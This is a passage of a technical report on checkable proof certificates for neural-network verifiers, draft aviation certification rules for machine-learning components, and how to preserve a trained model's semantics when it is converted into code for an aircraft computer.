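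In a test of the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, Marabou reported that 113 had no counterexample. The proofs for those 113 had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the queries.

The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. Isac and colleagues gave each leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed within 20 seconds per leaf that there was no counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but some of its proofs contained errors, probably because of rounding. This suggests running a fast verifier first and giving a slower, exact solver only the few leaves that fail the check.

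Marabou simplifies each query before it starts producing a proof, and the certificate does not cover that step. Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because these could not yet produce proofs. Users also had to trust the checker, which was an ordinary C++ program.

### Verifying the checker

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues removed the need to trust the C++ checker by writing a new one in Imandra, a programming language combined with a theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

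The proof follows the structure of the tree. At a leaf, the easy half of Farkas' lemma shows that no solution exists. At a split, any solution to the original case must also solve one of the two branches, because a ReLU is always either active or inactive. If neither branch has a solution, the original case has none either. Repeating this argument from the leaves up to the root shows that the whole query has no solution. The harder half of the lemma is unnecessary, because a checker only has to be right about the certificates it receives.

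Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on a network that predicts collisions between vehicles and on a robot controller. The times are averages per query:

| Network | Proofs checked | Solving with Marabou | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction, 137 ReLUs | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller, 32 ReLUs | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

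Both checkers accepted every proof. The verified checker took almost five times as long as Marabou took to find the answer, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues also blame the simple lists they used to store data, which are easy to reason about but slow, so a faster version should be possible.

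The experiment excluded 50 of the 506 proofs that Marabou produced because they were 5 megabytes or larger. It also excluded the lemmas about ReLUs described above, since the team switched off the methods that need them. The user still has to trust Imandra. They also have to trust the step that turns the network file into equations and bounds, because the theorem starts from those equations.

Proof size is a problem in practice. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the proofs as extremely large and presents an algorithm that reduces their size by 37% to 82%. This is possible because the same contradiction can have several proofs. But no method is likely to keep every proof short. Isac and colleagues note that producing a polynomial-size proof for every true property would imply that NP equals coNP, an unproven claim that most computer scientists expect to be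 false.

Verifiers other than Marabou are starting to produce proofs. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have worked on this with Dwyer. Like Marabou, NeuralSAT searches by fixing the states of ReLUs, so its cases form a tree that can serve as the outline of a proof.

### Defining the network inside a proof assistant

A certificate can be correct but describe the wrong network. If the program that wrote the equations misread the model file, the checker will confirm a property of a different network from the one intended for use. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of padding, the rule for extending an image at its edges. A robustness certificate based on the wrong padding rule is still valid, but for a different computation.

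The TorchLean framework defines the network inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In Lean, a small core called the kernel does this checking, so errors in the rest of the system should not cause Lean to accept an invalid proof.

TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical definition. The same graph can take different kinds of numbers:

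- real numbers, for mathematical proofs
- 32-bit floating-point numbers, for running the network
- intervals or linear formulas, for computing bounds

The small network's graph outputs about 0.8 for the input (0.9, 0.3). When each input is instead the interval from 0 to 1, the graph outputs the range from 0 to 2, the same loose bound as before. Both results come from the same definition of the network, so there is no separate copy for the verifier to interpret incorrectly.

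The framework includes interval bounds and CROWN-style linear bounds, and it can check certificates produced by outside tools. CROWN's bounds are well suited to this because any permitted α and β give a valid bound, so a checker only has to recompute the bound once with the values the verifier found.

TorchLean still relies on some unverified parts. It can run networks on graphics processors, but George and colleagues treat the code for this as an external component and do not claim to have verified it. A proof about the graph therefore applies to such a run only if the graphics code does what its definition requires. Someone must also check that the definitions in Lean match the operations in the original model. These assumptions are smaller and more clearly stated than the assumption that an entire verifier is correct.

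### Should verifiers have to supply proofs?

Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of VNN-COMP is to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. SobolBox could then no longer earn points for its guesses, and ACT would have to supply proofs for the small transformers, where it reported proving all 200 properties. People could also trust an answer whose certificate had passed a verified checker without reviewing the verifier's code, which in Vibecheck's case was written by AI.

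Such a rule would be difficult to introduce soon. Isac, Desmartin and their colleagues checked proofs for networks with at most 300 ReLUs. The fastest verifiers use rounded arithmetic on graphics processors to examine huge numbers of cases, and a complete certificate would have to account for every case.

The extra time is easier to justify for small networks in safety-critical systems. A manufacturer may need to verify a final version of a controller only once, so waiting 25 seconds, or even a day, for an independent check is a minor delay. A short checker is also much easier to examine than a large verifier, which matters because certification rules can require evidence about the tools as well as the product.

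## What do certification rules ask of a learned component?

Aviation authorities ask for evidence that an aircraft's software meets its requirements and does nothing harmful, but they do not currently demand a formal proof for a neural network. For conventional software, manufacturers produce this evidence by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can trace requirements to a network's weights in this way, so authorities and industry are writing new rules, most of which are still drafts as of December 2026.

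### Approving conventional avionics software

Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard developed by the American organization RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE and in use since 2011. It assigns software to a level according to the worst effect that a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
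| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every decision both ways, with each condition shown to matter |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | 69 | Every decision both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much higher crew workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Engineers begin with requirements for the whole system. They refine these into high-level requirements for the software and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. At levels A to C, they must document how every requirement traces to code and every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Tracing backward exposes code that has no matching requirement and might do something unintended in flight.

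The tests are based on the requirements too, and engineers measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

A supplement called DO-333 lets formal analysis replace some of the reviews and tests. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code cannot show that the code works with the hardware. A neural-network verifier would have difficulty meeting these conditions, because ONNX files have no formal semantics and a proof over the real numbers falsely assumes that the program does not round.

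Another document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. A manufacturer has to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The rules are stricter for code generators than for verifiers because a code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft, while a verifier can only miss an existing one. For level A software, an unchecked code generator needs the highest of five qualification levels, and a verification tool needs one of the lowest two.

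At level C, a verifier needs only the lowest level of tool qualification. The manufacturer mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs, and doesn't have to examine how its developers wrote it. This is a modest safeguard, since several verifiers gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. Proof certificates could provide a better one, because the manufacturer could then qualify the short certificate checker instead of the long verifier. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

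### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose the small network must sound the alarm whenever x1 is at least 0.8. A programmer could write one line that compares x1 with 0.8, and anyone could trace that line to the requirement. The network also meets the requirement, as the linear bounds showed earlier, but only because the −x2 in one ReLU cancels the x2 in the other. No single weight implements the requirement, and changing any weight could affect every other property of the network.

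SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the committee drafting the new standard, says the gap in current certification is that the machine produces the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to functional needs. Engineers cannot fill this gap by writing the missing low-level requirements themselves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that manufacturers use machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility.

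Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help much either. Suppose we write each ReLU in the network with the hidden spike as a decision, "if z is positive, output z, otherwise output 0". All five ReLUs are active at (1, 0.5) and inactive at (0.2, 0.4), so these two tests exercise every decision both ways. This satisfies even the level A criterion, since each decision has only one condition. The outputs are 1 and 0, both below the limit of 1.2, so the tests miss the spike, which reaches 3.505.

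Traceability is lost only between the requirements and the weights. Once the weights are final, they can serve as a detailed specification to which programmers can trace their code in the usual way. In its Concept Paper Issue 2 (March 2024), EASA therefore expects existing software guidance to cover most of the work of turning a trained model into a program. It makes an exception for graphics processors, which need new guidance because their timing and internal interactions are hard to predict.

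### Learning assurance

EASA proposes "learning assurance" for the part that existing guidance does not cover. Learning assurance is a planned set of activities to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and withstand disturbances.

The Concept Paper arranges these activities in a W. Conventional development follows a V, down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. With a trained network there are two descents and two climbs, one for the model and one for the program that runs it:

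1. Define the requirements, including the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the component has to work. For a camera system this might include weather, brightness and blur.
2. Collect and label data that represent those conditions, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model and verify it with the test set.
4. Convert the verified model into a program for the target computer.
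5. Verify the program and integrate it with the rest of the system.
6. Confirm that the data and the verification covered the whole domain, then check the original requirements.

The process still starts with requirements, but much of the evidence now concerns data. Developers evaluate the model over all pairs of parameters in the operational domain, for example every combination of fog and low light, as the counterpart to exercising every decision in the code. This is more relevant to a network than code coverage, but it is still testing, and it could miss a fault that depends on three parameters at once.

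One objective asks for a numerical limit on the generalization gap, the difference between the model's error rate in development and in operation. A classical limit uses the VC dimension, d, which measures how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. With n training examples, the gap is below

√((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If d is 10,000, n is a million and δ is 0.001, the limit is 0.23. A model that is wrong on 1% of its training data might then be wrong on 24% of new data. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such limits are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

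A large separate test set gives a much tighter limit. With a million independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the gap below 0.2 percentage points with the same probability. But this limits only the average error for inputs drawn in the same way as the test data. It still allows rare failures, which a formal proof would rule out in the region it covers.

EASA left many of the practical methods to a two-year research project, MLEAP, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues found in *MLEAP Final Report* that no single method or tool could establish whether a data set was complete and representative, and that all the methods they tried needed careful interpretation by experts. They also warned that some measures used to predict generalization get worse as generalization gets better. Manufacturers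 therefore have a list of objectives but no settled way to show that they have met some of them.

### Robustness, stability and formal methods

EASA distinguishes stability from robustness, though machine-learning researchers often call both robustness. Stability concerns ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the applicant must verify it throughout the operational domain. Robustness concerns adverse conditions, including fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs chosen to cause a mistake. Both objectives apply to the trained model and again to the program.

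Local robustness, as verifiers use the term, is closer to what EASA calls stability, but the stability objective covers every image the system might receive in its domain. The Concept Paper accordingly calls formal methods promising for the robustness objective but limited to local evaluations. This is fair for networks that process camera images but too pessimistic for networks with a few physical inputs, since verifiers have proved ACAS Xu properties over large parts of the space of encounters.

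EASA's example of how to use formal methods is also modest, because it uses a solver to find counterexamples rather than to prove that none exist. The solver searches for inputs that cause the network to make errors, and the developers add these to the training data and retrain the network.

The Concept Paper's strongest wording concerns the conversion of the trained model into a program. The applicant has to show that the conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties, within stated tolerances, and specific methods, "e.g. formal methods", are "expected to be necessary" for this. The wording does not require proofs, because formal methods are only an example, and the introduction to the same step offers the option of running the program on the same test data and obtaining the same results. The objective also concerns the match between model and program, so a faithful copy of an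 unsafe network would meet it.

### What explainability means here

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable detail and timing depend on the audience. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information that helps them during the operation, perhaps within seconds. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need much more detail about how the application works internally, and have more time to study it.

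For the second group, the listed purposes include establishing causal links between inputs and outputs, finding the model's limits, and identifying regions where it performs poorly. The abductive explanations and exact maps described earlier could serve some of these purposes for a small network. EASA also counts explainability during development as evidence that the model has no unintended function. Backward tracing provides this evidence for ordinary code.

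The Concept Paper accepts that opening the "AI black box" may not always be possible, and does not require a complete explanation of a network. It asks the applicant to address the remaining risk in some other way.

### Rules still in draft

EASA's Concept Paper is guidance, not law, and covers only some uses. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only where a failure of the component falls into level C or below. The limit for learning without labels is level D. The paper excludes networks that continue to learn in service.

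Since then EASA has published two further proposals:

- A Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.
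- A proposed third issue of the Concept Paper followed in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as well as symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, formed in 2019, is writing it. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August to mid-September of that year. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In December 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due by June 2027.

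The 2025 draft applies only to supervised models whose weights stay fixed. On aircraft, it covers functions up to level C, so a manufacturer cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. EASA sets the same limit for aircraft, but for air traffic control on the ground, the draft admits one class of software more critical than EASA would initially accept. The draft does not cover information security or human factors. The committee describes its approach as performance-based, with safety defined by performance thresholds and acceptable error. This statistical idea of safety is quite different from proof that a property holds for every input.

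Manufacturers can still seek approval before the standard appears, but they must agree the terms with the authority case by case. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, which sets extra requirements for a feature that existing rules do not cover. It finds that the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

### Research for the American regulator

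The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that existing practices contain no assurance requirements for learning from data. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles, priorities and plans but leaves detailed methods for later.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA-sponsored project, evaluates current verification and validation methods. It concludes that safety-critical use needs significant advances in assurance frameworks and certification processes, and that engineers need better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models. It recommends AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The report came out in June 2026,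 but the project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so its conclusions do not account for the latest verifiers.

The project also examined run-time assurance, which limits the damage a network can do instead of proving that the network is correct. Cofer (2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network proposes a new flight path, and a conventional planner proposes a backup. A monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and chooses one of the two plans. The team also tested an intentionally defective network.

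With this design, most of the safety case can rest on the monitor and the backup, which engineers can trace and test in the conventional way. The design works only if the monitor can recognize a bad decision in time. It can do so when danger depends on positions and speeds, but a monitor for a network that detects obstacles in camera images would need another way to detect those obstacles.

In another FAA-sponsored report, Paul, Prince and colleagues base their safety argument on three "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of activities. Developers must show that they defined the right behaviour, that the product behaves as defined, and that anything else in the product causes no unacceptable harm. The argument does not depend on tracing each weight, but someone still has to define the right behaviour.

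### Do any standards demand formal proof?

The claim that regulators demand formal proof has some basis in the standards for conventional software outside aviation. The catalogue text for ISO/IEC's (2025) draft standard on testing AI lists ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for industrial systems and EN 50128 for railways as recommending formal verification. These standards grade their recommendations. ISO 26262 gives formal verification its weaker grade, "recommended", and only at the two strictest of its four levels. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 "highly recommends" formal proof at the strictest of its four levels, and a developer who omits it has to justify the decision. This is the closest to a demand, but it applies to programs that people have written from a specification.

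The standards that bear on neural networks are less strict, or do not cover them:

| Standard | What it covers | Position on proofs about neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Robustness of neural networks in any sector | Explains how to choose and apply formal methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Asks for a safety argument with evidence, and leaves the choice of methods largely to the manufacturer |
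| IEC 61511 (2016) | Safety systems in process plants | Does not consider neural networks |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is the only one of the three devoted to formal methods. It is organized around four kinds of property: stability (whether the output stays the same over a region), sensitivity (how much the output varies), relevance (how much each input matters) and reachability (which states a system can get into). The methods it covers include solvers, abstract interpretation, which includes interval and zonotope bounds, and model checking, which explores the possible states of a system. Engineers who decide to prove robustness can follow the standard, but it does not require any manufacturer to do so.

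ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the existing car-safety standards. A manufacturer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, verify and validate it, and monitor it in use, much as under EASA's learning assurance. A proof could support the resulting safety argument alongside test results and limits on where the car may drive.

IEC 61511 deals with systems that shut down a chemical plant or refinery when something goes wrong. It assumes that engineers program these systems in simple, restricted languages, and refers anyone who uses a general-purpose language to IEC 61508. That standard advises against using AI to correct faults at every safety level except the least strict. A company that wants to put a neural network in a plant's emergency shutdown system therefore has no accepted route, even with a proof.

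A rule that required formal proof would also have to specify what to prove. An authority could require a collision-avoidance network to give particular advice at particular distances and speeds, but for a camera system that has to recognize a runway, it would face the same specification problem that the carmaker has with pedestrians.

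## What must be preserved when a trained model is put on an aircraft computer?

Engineers gather most of their evidence about a neural network in the framework that trained it, such as Keras or PyTorch. In flight, a different program on different hardware computes the outputs. The evidence applies to that program only if the engineers can show that converting the model has not changed anything that matters.

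In conventional avionics, developers verify requirements on the target computer unless they can justify relying on evidence from elsewhere. Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose such a justification for neural networks.

### From training framework to target computer

Their method distinguishes three versions of a model:

1. The *training-framework model* is the trained network as the framework runs it. Engineers measure its accuracy, stability and robustness in this form.
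2. The MLMD describes the network's operations, how they connect, and the trained weights. It leaves out anything needed only for training, such as the learning rate.
3. The *target model* is the program on the aircraft, together with its processor, compiler and settings.

Each conversion can change the function the model computes. An exporter determines which operations appear in the MLMD, a code generator turns them into C, and a compiler turns the C into machine instructions. Valot and colleagues also had to edit every exported model, because the code generators supported only some of its operations.

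*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives an example of how a conversion can go wrong. Max pooling, a common operation in image networks, slides a window over the data and keeps the largest value at each position. If the last window does not fit, the framework adds padding at the edges. For the row 1, 5, 2 and a window of two values that moves two places at a time, Keras can pad only the right side, giving the windows (1, 5) and (2, padding) and the outputs 5 and 2. PyTorch pads both sides, giving the windows (padding, 1) and (5, 2) and the outputs 1 and 5. A converter that simply copies "max pooling with padding" from one framework to the other produces a different network.

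Engineers could avoid relying on the conversion by repeating all the tests on the target computer. They could also reverse-engineer the training framework and copy its calculations exactly, but this takes a lot of work and must be repeated when the framework changes. Valot and colleagues look for an approach between these two. They interpret the draft standard ED-324 as setting two objectives: the MLMD must define every operation and connection unambiguously, and the target model must preserve that meaning.

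Under their definition of *semantics preservation*, the target model must implement the MLMD and meet every performance limit on the test data that the trained model meets. The two models' outputs need not be identical.

### Four levels of detail

An MLMD can leave more or less to the programmer. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What the description fixes | In the small network |
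|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mathematical functions | a = x1 + x2 − 1 over the real numbers |
| 1 | Number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit | x1, x2 and a are 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| 2 | The order of all elementary operations, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | First s = x1 + x2, then a = s − 1 |
| 3 | The hardware that stores each value and carries out each operation, and the rounding rule | Store s in a 32-bit register and round to the nearest number |

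Level 2 gives every addition and multiplication in order, but it doesn't fix how the results are rounded. Many processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. With separate instructions, it rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51 and gets 0. With the combined instruction, it gets 0.0029. A compiler may choose either one. It may also keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits, or move it to memory and lose them.

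An MLMD is an execution-level description only at level 3, where the target model's outputs should match the training framework's bit for bit. A description at a lower level is easier to write and implement, but the outputs can differ more, so the trained model needs to exceed the minimum performance by enough to allow for the difference.

### The error budget

Valot and colleagues calculate how much room there is. Let R be the largest error that the designer accepts, and suppose the trained model's error on the test data is never more than E. If the target model's output differs from the trained model's by at most ε, its error is at most E + ε. The target therefore meets the requirement if

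ε ≤ R − E

If the allowed error is 0.05 and the trained model has an error of 0.03, the implementation on the aircraft computer may deviate from the model by up to 0.02. For example, if the true value is 2, the trained model might output 2.03 and the implementation 2.05. If the trained model already had an error of 0.05, the implementation would have to reproduce its outputs exactly.

Other performance measures need their own formulas. The average absolute error can also rise by at most ε. For a classifier, engineers can assume every score shifts by ε in the least favourable direction and count how many test images would still get the right label. They repeat this for several values of ε and pick one that leaves enough accuracy. For an object detector, they can move the corners of each predicted box by ε in whichever direction reduces its overlap with the true box.

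For measures based on squared errors, the published formula underestimates how much the error can increase. It limits the increase in mean squared error to ε² + 2ε × |bias|, where the bias is the average error, counting errors that are too low as negative. Suppose a trained model's output is 0.1 too high on one input and 0.1 too low on another, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 0.01. If the target computer shifts both outputs another 0.02 in the wrong direction, the mean squared error rises to 0.0144, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.0104. Replacing |bias| with the average absolute error gives the correct limit.

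This method lets two teams work separately. The designers compare the trained model with the true values and calculate ε. The implementers only have to compare two sets of outputs, so they don't need the true values or the performance measures.

### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two networks for helicopters. One is a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, and it estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 measurements at each of 16 moments. The other estimates the loads on the aircraft and has three ordinary layers with ReLUs.

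They ran both on an Intel server and on an NXP T1042, a processor designed for embedded systems. On the server, a modified version of ONNX Runtime let them try several number formats. On the T1042, they ran C code compiled without optimization. The table gives the largest deviation from the trained model on 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load estimator:

| Number format and computer | Weight (limit 0.008) | Loads (limit 0.015) |
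|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, T1042 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16, server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
| 16-bit integers, server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers, server | 0.002 | 0.01 (fails) |
| 12-bit integers, server | 0.02 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 (fails) | 0.1 (fails) |

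The published deviations have only one significant digit, so the two failures listed as 0.01 are presumably slightly above the 0.015 limit. Bfloat16, a 32-bit floating-point number cut down to 16 bits, does worse than the usual 16-bit format because it keeps fewer significant digits.

On the T1042, the deviations are more than 10,000 times smaller than the limits. The server's 64-bit version of the weight estimator deviates by 0.0000006, hardly less than the 32-bit version, because the trained model itself uses 32-bit numbers and a more precise calculation does not reproduce its rounding errors.

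Both limits come from a measure based on squared errors. With the corrected formula, they would fall to roughly 0.003. The 32-bit versions would still pass easily, but several of the 16-bit versions would be close to the limit. Those 16-bit versions might still perform well, because the worst case occurs only if nearly every deviation pushes the output in the wrong direction.

### Why agreement on test data does not carry over a proof

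The comparison covers only a few thousand inputs, so it can't show that a property proved for every input in a region still holds after conversion. Suppose a verifier has proved that the small network never outputs more than 1.2, and a faulty conversion turns it into the network with the hidden spike. The two networks agree at every point of the test grid, so the conversion passes for any error budget, but the deployed program violates the proved bound.

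Even identical outputs would not solve this problem if engineers checked them only on test data. Valot and colleagues also define bit-accurate replication in terms of the data set. To show that outputs match on every input, engineers need an argument about the program itself, for instance that it performs the same operations as the original, in the same order and with the same rounding.

Valot and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that future work could prove the bound on ε or bound the probability of exceeding it. They also criticize EASA's guidance for confining this part of the verification to the test set, which may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation.

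A probability bound would be relatively easy to obtain. If the 4,288 samples were independent and none exceeded the deviation limit, engineers could be 99.9% confident that fewer than about 0.16% of similar inputs would exceed it. Samples from the same flight are not independent, so the actual evidence is weaker. But the comparison doesn't need true values, so engineers could run it on millions of unlabelled inputs. Even that would not rule out a rare fault like the spike.

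Carrying over a proof would require bounding the deviation for every input in the region and proving the property with a margin at least as large as that bound, as in the earlier calculation for rounding errors.

### Why ONNX leaves operations ambiguous

Valot and colleagues use ONNX for the MLMD because most frameworks and code generators support it. But they judge that it only more or less reaches level 0, because some operators lack important details. It records number formats but does not reach level 1, because it does not define what happens when a result is outside the range of its format.

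For example, the ONNX entry for the absolute-value operator, Abs, does not specify the correct result for every input it allows. The entry, reproduced in *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026), defines the output as y = |x| and allows 8-bit integers. These run from −128 to 127, so the absolute value of −128 does not fit. One program might return 127, the closest available number, while another might keep only the last eight bits of 128, which represent −128. A verifier that used the mathematical definition would prove that the output is never negative, which would be false for the second program.

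ONNX is meant to be independent of the program that runs a model, and its operators keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 18 versions of the operator set by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates. An MLMD based on ONNX therefore has to specify the version as well as the operators. Roy and colleagues make the same point about verification queries, whose meaning can depend on which operator set version the model file uses.

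Tools that rearrange ONNX graphs to make them faster may also introduce errors. According to *DiTOX Fault Detection and Localization in the ONNX Optimizer* (2026), nobody had thoroughly investigated whether the standard optimizer preserves a model's accuracy.

### A safer version of ONNX

The SONNX ("Safe ONNX") working group is specifying a subset of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales, ONERA, the French research organization CEA, the University of Minho and Critical Software among the group's members. The group began in 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it had announced no release date as of 2026.

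Members of the group had two papers accepted in 2026. The first, for the verification symposium SAIV, specifies individual operators. *SAIV26 / Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the accompanying code repository, shows how this works:

1. A document for human readers describes the operator in words, in mathematical notation and with examples. It also lists any restrictions that SONNX adds to the ONNX definition.
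2. An abstract specification states the mathematical meaning in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct.
3. A concrete specification describes a program that works on arrays in memory, and a proof shows that it meets the abstract specification.
4. Why3 generates C code from the concrete version.

The abstract version of addition only defines each element of the result as the sum of two input elements. The concrete version must also find each element in memory without reading past the end of an array. Slides from HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, describe further proofs about the generated C code, including proofs that it has no invalid memory accesses or integer overflows.

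The second paper, for the OVERLAY workshop, covers the graph that connects the operators. The graph's high-level definition allows any valid order of execution. A lower-level implementation fixes one order, and the researchers prove that this implementation is deterministic and correct.

So far the repository covers a subset of operators, and its example network is a logistic regression, which is essentially one layer. Critical Software expects the verified code to serve as a reference for testing faster implementations. The reference would be trustworthy, but the tests would not prove the faster code correct for every input.

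### NNEF and models split across processors

Gauffriau and colleagues chose another format, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), because its specification is more formal. An NNEF file is readable text with one instruction per line, and each instruction stores its result under a name. An engineer can therefore trace a piece of code back to a line in the file. Padding is also explicit, with separate numbers for the top, bottom, left and right. But NNEF has few users and little tool support.

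NNEF did not formally define when each instruction may run. Gauffriau and colleagues added this definition using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the values that are ready. An instruction can run once all its inputs have tokens, and it then produces tokens for its result. In the small network, a processor can compute a and b in either order, but it must compute both before y.

Execution order matters more when engineers divide a model among several processors. Aviation standards treat the parts as separate *items*, each with its own development process. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes how engineers refine a model into one or more item descriptions under the draft standard. The NNEF extension marks which instructions belong to each item and adds commands to send and receive values. Suppose one item of the small network computed a and another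 computed b. The second could send ReLU(b) to the first, which would wait for it before computing y. The items' Petri nets combine into one that behaves like the original model.

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the extension on an Nvidia Jetson Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor, using a network divided into three items. When they delayed one item by a second, the others ran in a different order, but the Petri net allowed that order too. They also compared the outputs with those of a PyTorch version on 100 random inputs, and the average difference was about 0.0000001.

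They could not reproduce PyTorch exactly because they could not find out which algorithm it used for convolutions, the main operation in image networks. They suspect it picks the fastest one by an undocumented rule. The whole network's run time also varied between 16 and 54 milliseconds over ten runs, although the code contained no branches that depended on the input. This makes it difficult to guarantee that a result will always arrive in time.

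### Code generators such as ACETONE

Avionics engineers need to know a program's worst-case execution time, because a correct output can be useless if it is late. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a code generator of the same name that addresses both this need and traceability. The generator turns a detailed description of a trained network into C code that preserves the model's semantics. An existing analysis tool, OTAWA, can then estimate the code's worst-case execution time.

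For the load estimator, the code generators ACETONE and onnx2c both produced code that deviated from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. Neither generator supports the recurrent layers in the weight estimator, so Valot and colleagues rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and used SCADE to generate the C code. Rebuilding a network by hand can introduce mistakes, so comparing the result with the trained model is more important.

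Work continues on making the code faster. Later versions of ACETONE can rewrite convolutions as matrix multiplications, which trades memory against speed. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) adapts the generator to processors with several cores. The 2026 DATE workshop programme *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning* describes Aidge, an open-source framework that incorporates the ACETONE approach and is starting to adopt SONNX.

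### Identical outputs or a bounded deviation?

Engineers who want to reuse evidence about the trained model can aim for identical outputs or accept a small deviation. What they can reuse also depends on whether they check test data or establish the result for every input:

| What engineers establish | Accuracy results | Proof about a region |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs on the test data | Carry over unchanged | Does not carry over |
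| Deviation of at most ε on the test data | Carry over if the error budget allows ε | Does not carry over |
| Identical outputs for every input in the region | Carry over for test data in the region | Carries over if it accounts for the trained model's own rounding |
| Deviation of at most ε for every input in the region | Carry over for test data in the region if the budget allows ε | Carries over if it also has a margin of at least ε |

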